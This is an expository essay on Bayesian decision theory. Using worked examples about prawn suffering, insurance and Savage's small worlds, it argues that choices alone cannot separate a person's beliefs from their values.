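# Why simplified Bayesian models can mislead about human values: the structure of utility functions

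## The ideal Bayesian agent and what people infer from it about human values

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. It describes an agent with a probability function, which assigns a number to each way the world might be based on how likely the agent thinks it is, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome based on how much the agent values it. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use the theory, sometimes as a standard of rational choice and sometimes as a rough description of what people do.

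The theory of the ideal Bayesian agent separates beliefs from values, and it allows a considerably wider range of utility functions than its simplest examples suggest. Evidence can bring two people's beliefs together, but it doesn't seem to bear on their utilities. People may therefore conclude that if two people share everything they know and still want different things, they must have different values and have nothing left to say to each other. That may be true of some disputes, but whether the theory implies it depends on what form a utility function can take.

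### How the model works

An *ideal Bayesian agent* has coherent probabilities, updates them by conditioning on evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Conditioning means dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In an example from *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Alice wins if a fair die shows three or less, so her probability of winning is 1/2. If she learns that the number is odd, only 1, 3 and 5 remain, two of which win, so her probability rises to 2/3. In general, the probability of E given F is the probability of E and F together, divided by the probability of F.

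Utilities come in when the agent has to act. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a small example. An agent's sister has pneumonia, and the agent can either give her penicillin or not. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. If her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0, the expected utility of giving the drug is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3, so the agent gives her the drug.

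Penicillin has no utility in this calculation. It has only *instrumental value*, because you want it as a means to something else. Your sister's life has *terminal value*, because you want it for its own sake. Instrumental values change with beliefs about cause and effect. If you came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, you would try to keep it away from her, even though your utility function had not changed.

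Suppose that saving your sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. You would not save her, yet it would be odd to conclude that you had only ever valued her life as a means. The formal model avoids this puzzle because it treats a whole course of events as one outcome, so "sister recovers, Earth destroyed" has a single, very low utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* accordingly describes outcomes as objects of non-instrumental preference. In everyday speech, though, people say "I want" about both penicillin and a sister's survival. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* blames this for a good deal of confusion in moral argument, where people who share values but disagree about the facts take one another for sociopaths.

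### What the representation theorems prove

In the early twentieth century, many economists doubted that a rational agent has numerical utilities. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that only people's choices could ground judgements of utility. A choice of tea over coffee shows that somebody prefers tea, but not by how much. The textbook's chapter *Preference* credits Frank Ramsey with solving this problem in 1926, by using choices made under uncertainty to learn more than the order of someone's preferences. If you like tea best, water least, and are indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, then coffee is halfway between tea and water on your utility scale.

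John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles with known probabilities, such as those in a casino, satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, extended the result to events such as horse races, for which nobody can supply an objective probability. He derived both a probability function and a utility function from preferences that obey his seven postulates. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If U represents an agent's preferences, so does any function ρU + σ with ρ greater than zero, and no other function does. If we assign 50 to life and 20 to death in the penicillin case, the expected utilities become 47 and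 29, and the choice stays the same.

Two of the axioms matter most. The first, ordering, requires that the agent either prefers one of any two acts or is indifferent between them, and that its preferences do not run in a circle. The second, *independence*, says informally that what an agent prefers to have happen in one possible world does not depend on what it thinks happens in other possible worlds. Suppose A or B might happen if a coin lands heads, and C or D if it lands tails. An agent that prefers "A if heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails" must also prefer "A if heads, D if tails" to "B if heads, D if tails". Without independence, the agent could not value each possible world separately and then take a weighted average, which is all expected utility is.

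Savage introduced his version, the sure-thing principle, with the example of a businessman thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy even without knowing who will win. Critics of the theory have usually criticized this axiom.

The theorems show that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, then these two functions represent them. They do not show that anything inside the agent stores or consults a utility function. An encyclopedia entry, *Decision Theory*, says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* compares this with eating. Most people take in roughly a set number of calories each day, as if they were counting, but hardly any of them count. The chapter on bounded rationality in *Belief, Desire, and Rational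 Choice* adds that an agent will often do better by acting out of habit or sticking to a plan it has already made, because computing expected utilities takes time and effort. A mathematician constructs the theorem's utility function from the agent's preferences, and whether choices alone settle which part of the construction is belief and which is value is a separate question.

### The inference from the model to human values

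The inference about human disagreement needs more than the theorems provide. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. An ideal agent's utility function is a fixed list of valuations, and the agent knows the whole list.
2. Evidence can correct an agent's beliefs but not its utilities.
3. Human beings approximate such agents.
4. So people who still differ after sharing the facts have different values and nothing to argue about.

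The ideal Bayesian agent with premise 1 added is what the following pages call the *simple model*.

The conclusion predates the theory. Robbins (1932) divided political differences into those about means, which scientific analysis can often resolve, and those about ends, where "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. He thought a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation would be unlikely to agree on the ethics of usury, but might agree unanimously on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, or at least produce a majority report with Lenin dissenting. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, likewise described differences in basic values as "differences about which men can ultimately only fight".

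The Bayesian vocabulary makes the same division between beliefs and values look exact. Karnofsky illustrates the hope behind it with a congressional debate over a spending bill. One speaker talks about families in need and another about the wages of future generations, and a listener cannot tell whether they disagree about what the bill would do or about whom to care for. If each side stated its probabilities and its values, the listener could tell which kind of disagreement it was, and could later check the probabilities against what happened.

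None of these writers defends all four steps, and some of their other claims count against the conclusion. Friedman thought that most disputes over economic policy among disinterested citizens in the West came from different predictions. He said that supporters and opponents of a minimum wage mostly agree in wanting a living wage for all, but disagree about whether the law would reduce poverty or increase it. This leaves open what to do about the disputes that really are over values. Robbins thought that economic analysis could show people that two of their ends exclude each other. His example was stable prices and stable exchange rates, which a country cannot have together when conditions in different monetary areas change at different rates. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* sets out a clean version of the model, but ends by remarking that we do not know what our own values are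 and can find out only through error-prone "cognitive archaeology", which directly contradicts premise 1 as a claim about human beings.

### What the theory supports and what the simple model adds

Bayesian decision theory does not require a utility function to be a short list of labelled goods. Savage allowed the consequences of an act to include a person's money and health, other people's welfare, God's will, and in general "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". Another essay by Yudkowsky, *Fake Utility Functions*, notes that a utility function can have any number of terms, and argues that a human one would need a great many, since parents do not derive their love for their children from some more general value. The terms can also be related. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a generative structure,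 so that an observer who knows some of a person's values can infer others. It also argues that habitually representing values by simple utility functions has hidden this structure.

One of Savage's postulates somewhat resembles premise 1. It requires that learning a fact never reverse an agent's preference between two consequences. His own example shows how little this rules out. Someone going to a picnic has to choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket because she can't afford both. She prefers the suit, but would switch if she learned that the picnic was not going to be near water. Savage does not count this as a violation, because he says owning the suit is properly an act, not a consequence. Consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Their descriptions include whatever facts matter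 to their value. So the postulate fixes the ranking only of outcomes that already include every relevant fact. People can still change their minds about anything they describe less fully, which includes nearly everything they argue about.

The other half of premise 1, that the agent knows its utilities, has even less support. Savage wanted decisions between acts to settle what a person prefers, and he distrusted answers to introspective questions. An agent can therefore satisfy all his postulates without any view about its own utility function. The idealisation does bring in self-knowledge in one way. An agent with coherent probabilities assigns probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what it is already certain of, and Savage noticed that such an agent could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. If its utilities were the result of a long calculation, it would know that result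 too. Human beings don't know everything that follows from what they know. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everybody accepts, but hardly anybody would win the money.

Premise 2 has better support. The theory has a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence and no matching rule for utilities, but it doesn't forbid revising utilities. The same textbook leaves open whether some basic desires are irrational and how basic desires may change over time, and different answers yield different models within one Bayesian family. Savage himself used the axioms to correct his preferences. If he found that he preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he discovered a contradiction in his beliefs, and he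 had no difficulty reversing one of the three. Binmore recounts the best-known case, from a meeting in Paris, where Savage gave inconsistent answers to a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais and then revised them until they were consistent. No new fact about the world prompted the revision. Because this is correction by logic, it seems to leave premise 2, which concerns evidence, untouched. It still counts against the conclusion, because pointing out an inconsistency is one of the most common ways of arguing with somebody.

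On premise 3, Savage thought his postulates were at best a "crude and shallow" empirical theory of behaviour, and valued them as a check on his own decisions. Later experiments on human choice have confirmed that the postulates describe behaviour poorly. The experiments may also weaken the case for using them as a norm, since Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, contends that Savage's argument for that use relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. The forum essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* questions the model's usefulness for humans. One could in principle write down an enormously complex utility function for a person, but the model suits machines designed to have stable preferences, and the essay warns that its built-in assumptions mislead our intuitions about humans.

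Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose two doctors have read the same trials and both want the patient to live, but one expected the drug to work and the other was sceptical. After conditioning on the same evidence, they may still give different probabilities and recommend different treatments. Binmore stresses that probabilities in Savage's sense can rest on little or no objective data, so there is no particular reason for one person's to resemble another's. Inferring that people have different utilities because they share the facts and still choose differently requires a *common prior*, the assumption that agents would have the same probabilities if they had the same information. Savage's postulates do not imply this assumption, which Robert Aumann's agreement theorem also requires.

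### Savage's small worlds

Savage also limited where the theory applies. Formally, his agent makes one decision, a complete plan for every contingency, and he summed up this attitude in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the proverb would have a person consider every possible policy for the rest of his life and choose one now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability, and added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People can, however, isolate a *small world*, a problem with few enough states and acts that looking before leaping is feasible. He had no general rule for isolating one, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

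Binmore complains that modern Bayesians have forgotten the restriction to small worlds. He compares them to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for triangles on the Earth's surface, where the angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Only in a small world can Alice go through every piece of information she might receive and adjust her gut feelings until they are consistent. In a large world, something may happen whose implications she never explored, and it may then be quite sensible for her to think again from the beginning. Binmore's reading is perhaps a little stronger than Savage's text. Savage was willing to reason about the *grand world*, which contains everything relevant to a person's life, and said that this idealisation had guided the argument of his book. But he did so "tongue in cheek", and he based any claim to realism on the hope that small decisions reproduce the grand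 one in miniature.

What happens to values when we move from the grand world to a small one matters a good deal for premise 1. Savage considers Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes, each with its own utility. But how much the convertible is worth to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and how much the cash is worth depends on inflation and whether someone in his family falls ill. What looks like a consequence in the small world is an act with uncertain results in the grand one, and its utility is an expected utility. Savage concluded that a consequence in the strict sense is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

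So an agent can appear to have a fixed list of valuations simply because the analysis stopped early. When people state their values, they name things like freedom, equality or less crime, which are much closer to Jones's convertible than to a complete course of events. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes that someone may think of reducing crime as an ultimate aim, then discover that they valued it for the sake of human lives and happiness. Evidence can change how much a person values such things, and people can argue about them even when they agree on all the facts of the immediate case.

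Savage found a further difficulty. Preferences within a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. Let *h* and *g* be two prizes, *h* the better one, and let P be the person's real probability function. The probability that an observer would derive from the person's small-world choices is then

Q(B) = P(B) × E(*h* − *g* | B) / E(*h* − *g*)

where E(*h* − *g*) is the expected difference in value between the prizes and E(*h* − *g* | B) is that difference given that B is true. The two functions agree only if the difference does not depend on B. Suppose that Jones thinks his holiday as likely as not, and that winning the convertible rather than nothing is worth 3 to him if the holiday comes off and 1 if it does not. The average is 2. An observer who watches him choose between lottery tickets that pay out the car or nothing, some of them depending on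 whether the holiday comes off, will derive a probability for the holiday of 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 75 per cent, when Jones's own figure is 50. Part of what he values has turned up in the record as something he believes.

Savage called a small world of this kind a *pseudo-microcosm*. He thought it unlikely that anybody would be fooled by one in practice. Some cases seem safe, such as drawing numbered tickets from a drum, where the draw affects a person's life only through the prize. But he could not find a usable test to identify the safe cases without taking the grand world more seriously than he wished, and he called that difficulty "to say the least, ground for caution".

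## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

Savage treated Jones's misread probability as a problem of small worlds, but a similar problem remains even with a complete list of a perfectly rational agent's preferences, covering every act it might choose. Several combinations of probabilities and utilities would still fit the list, so an observer could predict everything the agent does without knowing how much of it comes from belief and how much from value.

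### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

Economists speak of *state-dependent utility* when a given prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to eat prawns and does not know whether prawns can suffer. Eating them is worth 2 if they cannot and −10 if they can, and abstaining is worth 0 either way. If the agent gives probability 0.05 to their being able to suffer, then

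EU(eat) = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4

and it eats the prawns. Now multiply the probability of suffering by 8, which makes it 0.4, and divide the utility in that state by 8, which makes it −1.25. The probability that prawns cannot suffer has to fall from 0.95 to 0.6, a factor of about 0.63, so divide the 2 by the same factor to get about 3.17. The expected utility of eating is then

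0.6 × 3.17 + 0.4 × (−1.25) = 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4

once again. So the agent may be nearly sure that prawns feel nothing and care a great deal in case they do, or it may think their suffering quite likely and not mind it much.

The recipe is general. Write p(s) for the probability of state *s* and u(x, s) for the utility of getting *x* in that state. Pick any positive factor k(s) for each state, multiply the probabilities by these factors, and renormalise so that they add up to 1:

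q(s) = k(s) × p(s) / K, where K = Σ k(s) × p(s)

v(x, s) = u(x, s) × K / k(s)

The product q(s) × v(x, s) equals p(s) × u(x, s). An act's expected utility is a sum of such products, so it stays the same. Since the factors can be any positive numbers, the agent's choices are compatible with every probability function that treats the same states as possible. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives the same result for a model in which utility depends on what would have happened under other decisions. Preferences identify neither utility nor probability in that model when only their product matters.

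Watching the agent for longer does not show which description is right, even if we see it gather evidence and learn. If it is offered a perfect test for prawn suffering, the plan of testing first and eating only if the result is reassuring has an expected utility of 1.9 on both descriptions (0.95 × 2 on one and 0.6 × 3.17 on the other). On both, the agent also gives up prawns as soon as it meets evidence more than 3.8 times as likely if prawns can suffer as if they cannot, although its probability that they can suffer is then about 17 per cent on one description and 72 per cent on the other.

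### How Savage's theorem gets a unique probability

Savage's theorem gives a single probability function because the form of its utility function rules out the rescaling. Savage assigns each consequence one number, whatever the state in which it occurs. Dividing utilities by 8 in one state and by 0.63 in another would give the same consequence two different values, so the theorem excludes the rescaled pair and leaves only the pair with state-independent utility.

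This would settle the matter if we knew that the agent's utilities were state-independent. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how little we can learn about that from its preferences. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a compact version of their two-currency example. Suppose a pound trades for one dollar if some event E happens and for two dollars if it does not, and the sums are small enough that each extra dollar in a given state is worth as much as the last. The agent is indifferent between a dollar if E and a dollar if not E. If a dollar has the same value in both states, E must have probability 1/2. But the agent will also be indifferent between two pounds if E and one pound if not E, since each is worth two dollars in its own state. If a pound has the same value in both states, E must have probability 1/3. The preferences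 obey Savage's postulates whichever currency the observer counts in, so we cannot tell from them which currency has the same value in both states.

We can give each consequence a single utility by including in its description whatever matters to its value, as Savage argued about the bathing suit. Eating prawns that suffer and eating prawns that feel nothing are then two different consequences. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an act that results in eating suffering prawns in a world where prawns cannot suffer. There is no such act, and the more fully we describe the consequences, the more the theorem depends on preferences among acts nobody could perform.

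### Is state-independence a fact or a convention?

Part of the assumption is factual, and choices can test that part. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops a case from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two equally likely. If she lives, a sum of money *x* has utility *x* for him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and its utility will be √*x*. He must choose between a bet on her death and a bet on an event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the second and seems to think that event more probable than her death. With a prize of 9, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the second 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he chooses the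 first and seems to think the reverse.

Savage's fourth postulate forbids this pattern, because it requires a person to prefer the same bet whatever the size of the prize. Mr Smith's choices show that no state-independent utility function fits him, but they do not show that he is irrational. As Baccelli points out, the postulate requires him to have the same attitude to risk whether or not his wife survives, which rationality hardly demands.

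When a state-independent pair does exist, we cannot tell from choices whether it is the right one. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, separates the question of whether such a pair exists from the question of whether it is right, which he thinks economists have often confused. In his example, a man has lost all movement to a neurological illness and may or may not recover within the year. His wife would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must give his recovery a probability of 90 per cent. But she loves him and would much rather have money to spend in his company. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, the same purchase implies a probability of 10 per cent. Her preferences satisfy all the usual axioms, and an observer who infers 90 per cent has assumed that a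 dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

So it is a fact about the agent that a state-independent representation exists, but choosing that representation over its rivals is a convention. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, also concludes that the axioms do not imply the convention, which therefore "lacks choice-behavioral implications". Savage did not really dispute this. He told Aumann that the problem was serious but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

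This is often acceptable. Either figure is enough to predict which insurance the wife will buy. But predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer, or judging whether she is deceiving herself about her husband's chances, requires her actual belief. Tsakas allows the convention to be used to identify that belief only if we are confident that she has no stake in the outcome.

Whether she has an "actual belief" in the required sense is disputed. Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivists, who regard probabilities as a way of representing patterns in a person's preferences, with realists, who think that degrees of belief exist in their own right and help to cause those preferences. For a constructivist, the two descriptions of the prawn eater differ no more than Celsius and Fahrenheit. Realists can agree that some changes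 of scale, such as multiplying every probability by ten, leave the psychology being described unchanged. But a state-dependent rescaling can reverse which of two events she thinks more probable. If her probability that prawns suffer is 5 per cent, she considers it less likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of ten, and if it is 40 per cent, she considers it more likely. That looks like a difference in what she thinks, and the paper counts it as one. If the realists are right, there is a fact about what she believes, and state-independence is a guess about that fact that may be wrong.

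An agent's beliefs can be easier to infer from its choices when it departs from expected utility. Suppose an agent judges each act by whichever of two probabilities of prawn suffering, 5 or 40 per cent, makes that act look worse. A rescaling multiplies the probability of suffering by *a* and the probability of no suffering by *b*. The results must sum to 1 in both cases, so 0.05*a* + 0.95*b* = 1 and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 1. The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that the way utility depends on the state is the same for every act. That assumption does not help with the ideal Bayesian agent, which has only one probability function.

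### Mixing probability with utility

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that makes no use of state-independence, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a utility. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. As Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note, Bolker's axioms guarantee that a ratio of two measures represents the agent's preferences. Many different ratios will do. If P and U fit an agent, so do

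P′(X) = P(X) × (cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d)

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions. The quantity *ad* − *bc* must be positive, which keeps the preferences in order. The quantity cU(X) + d must be positive for every proposition that has some probability, so that no probability becomes negative. And it must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up. When *c* is 0 this is the familiar freedom to choose the zero and unit of utility. When *c* is anything else, the probabilities change too.

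To apply this to the prawns, we need a probability that the agent eats them, which we set at 1/2, independent of whether they can suffer. The certain proposition then has utility 0.7. We multiply each possibility's probability by its utility plus 20, divide the result by 20.7, and replace each utility U with 22U / (U + 20).

| Possibility | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, prawns cannot suffer | 0.475 | 2 | 0.505 | 2 |
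| Eats, prawns can suffer | 0.025 | −10 | 0.012 | −22 |
| Abstains, prawns cannot suffer | 0.475 | 0 | 0.459 | 0 |
| Abstains, prawns can suffer | 0.025 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 |

Eating now has an expected utility of about 1.44 and abstaining still has 0, so the agent eats. But the agent now assigns prawn suffering a probability of 2.3 per cent if it eats and 5 per cent if it abstains, which treats its choice of meal as evidence about whether prawns can suffer. Most observers would reject this description for that reason. Savage's framework excludes it because the probabilities of states in that framework do not depend on the act. In both cases, the objection comes from the observer rather than from the agent's preferences.

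The probabilities are unique only when the agent's utilities have no upper bound and no lower bound. In that case, any value of *c* other than 0 makes cU(X) + d negative somewhere. If the utilities are bounded, as they are in the table, more than one set of probabilities fits the agent's choices.

Wei Dai's essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports a closely related observation by Vladimir Nesov that if a probability function and a utility function represent an agent's preferences, two probability functions can represent them too, with no utility function. For a finite list of possibilities, the utilities are shifted and rescaled so that all of them are positive and their average, weighted by probability, is 1. Each possibility's probability is then multiplied by its utility. The results are positive and add up to 1, so they form a second probability function, Q, and the expected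 utility of an act A is Q(A) / P(A). If the prawn eater's utilities are shifted up by 20 and divided by 20.7, Q is the column P′ in the table. The expected utility is 0.517 / 0.5 for eating and 0.483 / 0.5 for abstaining, so the agent eats.

Nothing about P identifies it as the function that represents beliefs. We can also blend the two functions, replacing P with αP + (1 − α)Q and Q with βP + (1 − β)Q. Every ranking stays the same as long as α is greater than β and the blended values stay positive. With α at 0.75 and β at 0.25, each new function mixes what we called belief with what we called value.

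### Why people seem to have beliefs and values at all

If so many representations fit a person's choices, it is puzzling that people seem to have one in particular. Dai asks why human preferences should obey independence even approximately, and why, given that they do, we divide them into beliefs and values as we do. The division matters because we think of beliefs as right or wrong, and of values as closer to a person's own business. The essay's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want, in part by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones while treating their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary, the proposal's choice of what to correct is arbitrary too.

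One answer in the discussion under the essay is that keeping probability and utility separate is computationally convenient. An agent that stores two probability functions has to condition both on every new piece of evidence, while an agent that stores a probability and a fixed utility has to condition only the probability. Separation can also save storage. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions about 50 independent propositions, which has to keep track of more than a thousand trillion possible worlds. If it cares about only 20 of the propositions, and their values add together, 40 numbers are enough for its whole utility function. Probabilities allow similar savings where facts are independent. Mixing the two functions tends to destroy these savings. In the first column of the table, eating and suffering are independent, so two numbers fix all four probabilities.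 In the column P′ they are not independent, so it takes three.

This is a good reason for a mind to avoid the stranger mixtures, but it still leaves more than one possible pair of probabilities and utilities. The prawn eater with a probability of 0.4 and utilities of 3.17 and −1.25 needs no more storage than the one with a probability of 0.05 and utilities of 2 and −10.

Another commenter suggests that beliefs free of values make better building blocks for inference, planning and counterfactual reasoning. Sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners can do without the separation because their lives are too simple to benefit from it. An agent can keep using its beliefs when its goals change, but only if it has not inflated the probability of some event because the event mattered to its old goals. On this account, an agent's real beliefs are the part that would stay the same if its goals changed, and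 we cannot identify that part from its choices under its present goals.

A third proposal in the discussion is that evolution favoured a common prior, meaning that people begin with the same probabilities. Someone who has studied a question could then pass on a conclusion without passing on all the evidence. Natural selection would have moved as many of the differences between people as possible out of their probabilities and into their utilities. Nobody in the discussion offers evidence for this. If it were true, two people who still differed after sharing their information would appear to differ in values partly because the human way of dividing preferences into probabilities and utilities puts differences in the utilities.

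The essay also raises the possibility that the split is an accident of the environment in which humans evolved, rather than a feature of rational minds in general. Dai does not call this likely, but says it is too poorly understood to rule out. Some commenters deny that there is much of a split to explain. If a dog is poked with a hot poker whenever it barks, it will bark less, and two of these commenters give different explanations that both fit this behavior. One says that the dog has learned that barking leads to pain, and dislikes pain as much as ever. Another says that the connections that trigger barking have grown weaker, which is a change in neither beliefs nor values.

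### What an observer can conclude

Suppose a second woman is in the same position as the wife in Tsakas's example, but would pay up to $20,000 for the insurance. If money is worth the same to both women in every state, the first woman gives continued paralysis a probability of 10 per cent and the second gives it 20 per cent. An observer who is sure that they share the same beliefs, perhaps because they have talked to the same doctors, can explain the same choices by a difference in values. On this explanation, the ratio of money's value if the husband recovers to its value if he does not is 4/9 as large for the second woman as for the first. Any number of explanations in which the women differ in both beliefs and values will fit as well. An observer who concludes that they differ only in their values therefore needs a reason from outside their behaviour.

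Asking the people concerned may not reveal that reason. Winsberg (2024) argues in *Managing Values in Science* that they may not know it either. If someone asks you whether they have time to cross the road before a truck arrives, your "yes" combines an estimate of the truck's speed with a view of how bad it would be for them to be hit, compared with how good it would be to get across. You may be unable to say how much each contributed. Winsberg calls values and credences "entangled", meaning that they are distinct concepts, but neither observers nor the person deciding can separate them in practice. An observer also has to know what rule the person uses to combine them, which is seldom obvious. Winsberg concludes that scientists cannot hand over a list of the values behind their advice for others to check or replace.

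The practical part of this argument is persuasive, and recent work on choice data supports it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies a statistical model of choice to language models. It can estimate how closely choices follow expected utility, but finds that choices under uncertainty contain little information for telling beliefs from utilities. Winsberg is too optimistic in holding that the right decision problem will always reveal a person's values. If utilities can vary with the state, no decision problem can do this, because both descriptions of the prawn eater predict the same choice in every one.

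Some hypothetical questions separate beliefs from values better than choices do. We could ask the prawn eater how sure it would have to be that prawns suffer before it gave them up. An agent with utilities of 2 and −10 would say about 17 per cent, and one with utilities of 3.17 and −1.25 would say about 72 per cent. Karni and David Schmeidler use hypothetical preferences of this kind, in which people say what they would choose if the probabilities had specified values. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way. But we must then trust what people say about situations they are not in.

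Tsakas stays closer to real bets. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, with a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug and otherwise a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so her bets on which he took, conditional on whether he recovers, are a fair guide to her beliefs. Suppose these bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 80 per cent if he recovers and 40 per cent if he does not. Since the overall probability of the drug is 50 per cent, her probability of recovery must be 25 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. She therefore gives a probability of 0.05 to his taking the placebo and recovering, and 0.45 to his taking it and staying paralysed. This means she gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering without the drug, and the figure of 81 for the relative value of money follows. The method still needs assumptions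 that we cannot verify from her choices, such as that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, but these are much easier to believe than that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

Choices alone can still show which of two things an agent prefers in a given state, because the rescaling factors are always positive and can change only how much better one thing is than the other. However the prawn eater's utilities are rescaled in each state, it still prefers to abstain if prawns can suffer, whether the loss from eating them is 10 or 1.25. Someone who would keep eating prawns knowing that they suffer therefore has different values from the prawn eater, and changing either one's probabilities cannot remove the difference.

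## Utility functions that depend on uncertain facts

Two people can agree about what every possible case is worth and still order different dinners. Ann and Ben both value a plate of prawns at 2 if prawns cannot suffer and at −10 if they can, and both value going without at 0 either way. An observer could not read these numbers off their choices, so take it as given that the numbers are right. Ann gives a probability of 0.05 to prawns being able to suffer, like the prawn eater in the previous section, so eating has the same expected utility of 1.4 for her. Ben's probability is 0.4, which makes his expected utility

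0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8

so Ann eats the prawns and Ben does not.

At the table, this would probably sound like a disagreement about values, because Ben calls the dish cruel, Ann says there is nothing wrong with it, and neither mentions a probability. A listener who assumed that Ben shared Ann's probability of 5 per cent would have to conclude that he minds prawn suffering eight times as much as she does. In fact they have the same utility function and disagree about how likely it is that prawns can suffer.

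### Choosing and learning with a fact-dependent utility

Ann and Ben each have a *fact-dependent utility*, a utility function that values the same outcome differently according to how some uncertain fact turns out. It takes two arguments, an outcome *o* and a fact *f*, and the agent chooses by its expectation:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*f*) × P(*o* | *a*, *f*) × U(*o*, *f*), summed over every *o* and *f*

Savage's broad notion of a consequence already allows for this, but the simple model has trouble describing Ann. She knows her whole function U(*o*, *f*), but she doesn't know how much tonight's dinner is worth to her because she is uncertain about *f*. A zoologist might be able to tell her.

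With these utilities, anyone should eat the prawns if the probability of suffering is below 1/6 (about 16.7 per cent) and abstain if it is above. Suppose Ann and Ben read a study whose results were twice as likely if prawns can suffer as if they cannot. Ann's probability rises to about 10 per cent and Ben's to 57 per cent, so Ann still eats the prawns and Ben still abstains. If the results had been four times as likely, Ann's probability would have risen to 17 per cent and she would have abstained too. Results four times as likely if prawns *cannot* suffer would have lowered Ben's probability to 14 per cent, and he would have eaten the prawns, as Ann does. Evidence can therefore lead both of them to eat or both to abstain, even though their probabilities still differ.

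Both Ann and Ben also have a reason to find out whether prawns can suffer. If Ann could learn the truth before ordering, she would eat them only if they cannot suffer, and her expected utility would rise from 1.4 to 1.9, a gain of 0.5. Ben's would rise from 0 to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Ann gains by avoiding a small risk of doing something she would consider terrible, and Ben gains because he could enjoy the prawns if they cannot suffer. For someone with probability *p*, the truth is worth 10*p* when *p* is below 1/6 and 2(1 − *p*) when it is above. It is worth most, about 1.67, to a person at exactly 1/6, who is indifferent between the two dishes. A diner who valued prawns at 1.4 whether or not they can suffer would gain nothing from the same information.

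### Instrumental value, changed circumstances and changed minds

Fact-dependent utility is easy to confuse with instrumental value, which also varies with the facts. In the penicillin example, the drug's value depends on whether it cures pneumonia, but once the sister has recovered or died, there is nothing more to learn about how well things went. Ann, by contrast, can finish her dinner and remember all of it, yet still not know whether the evening was good or bad by her own standards.

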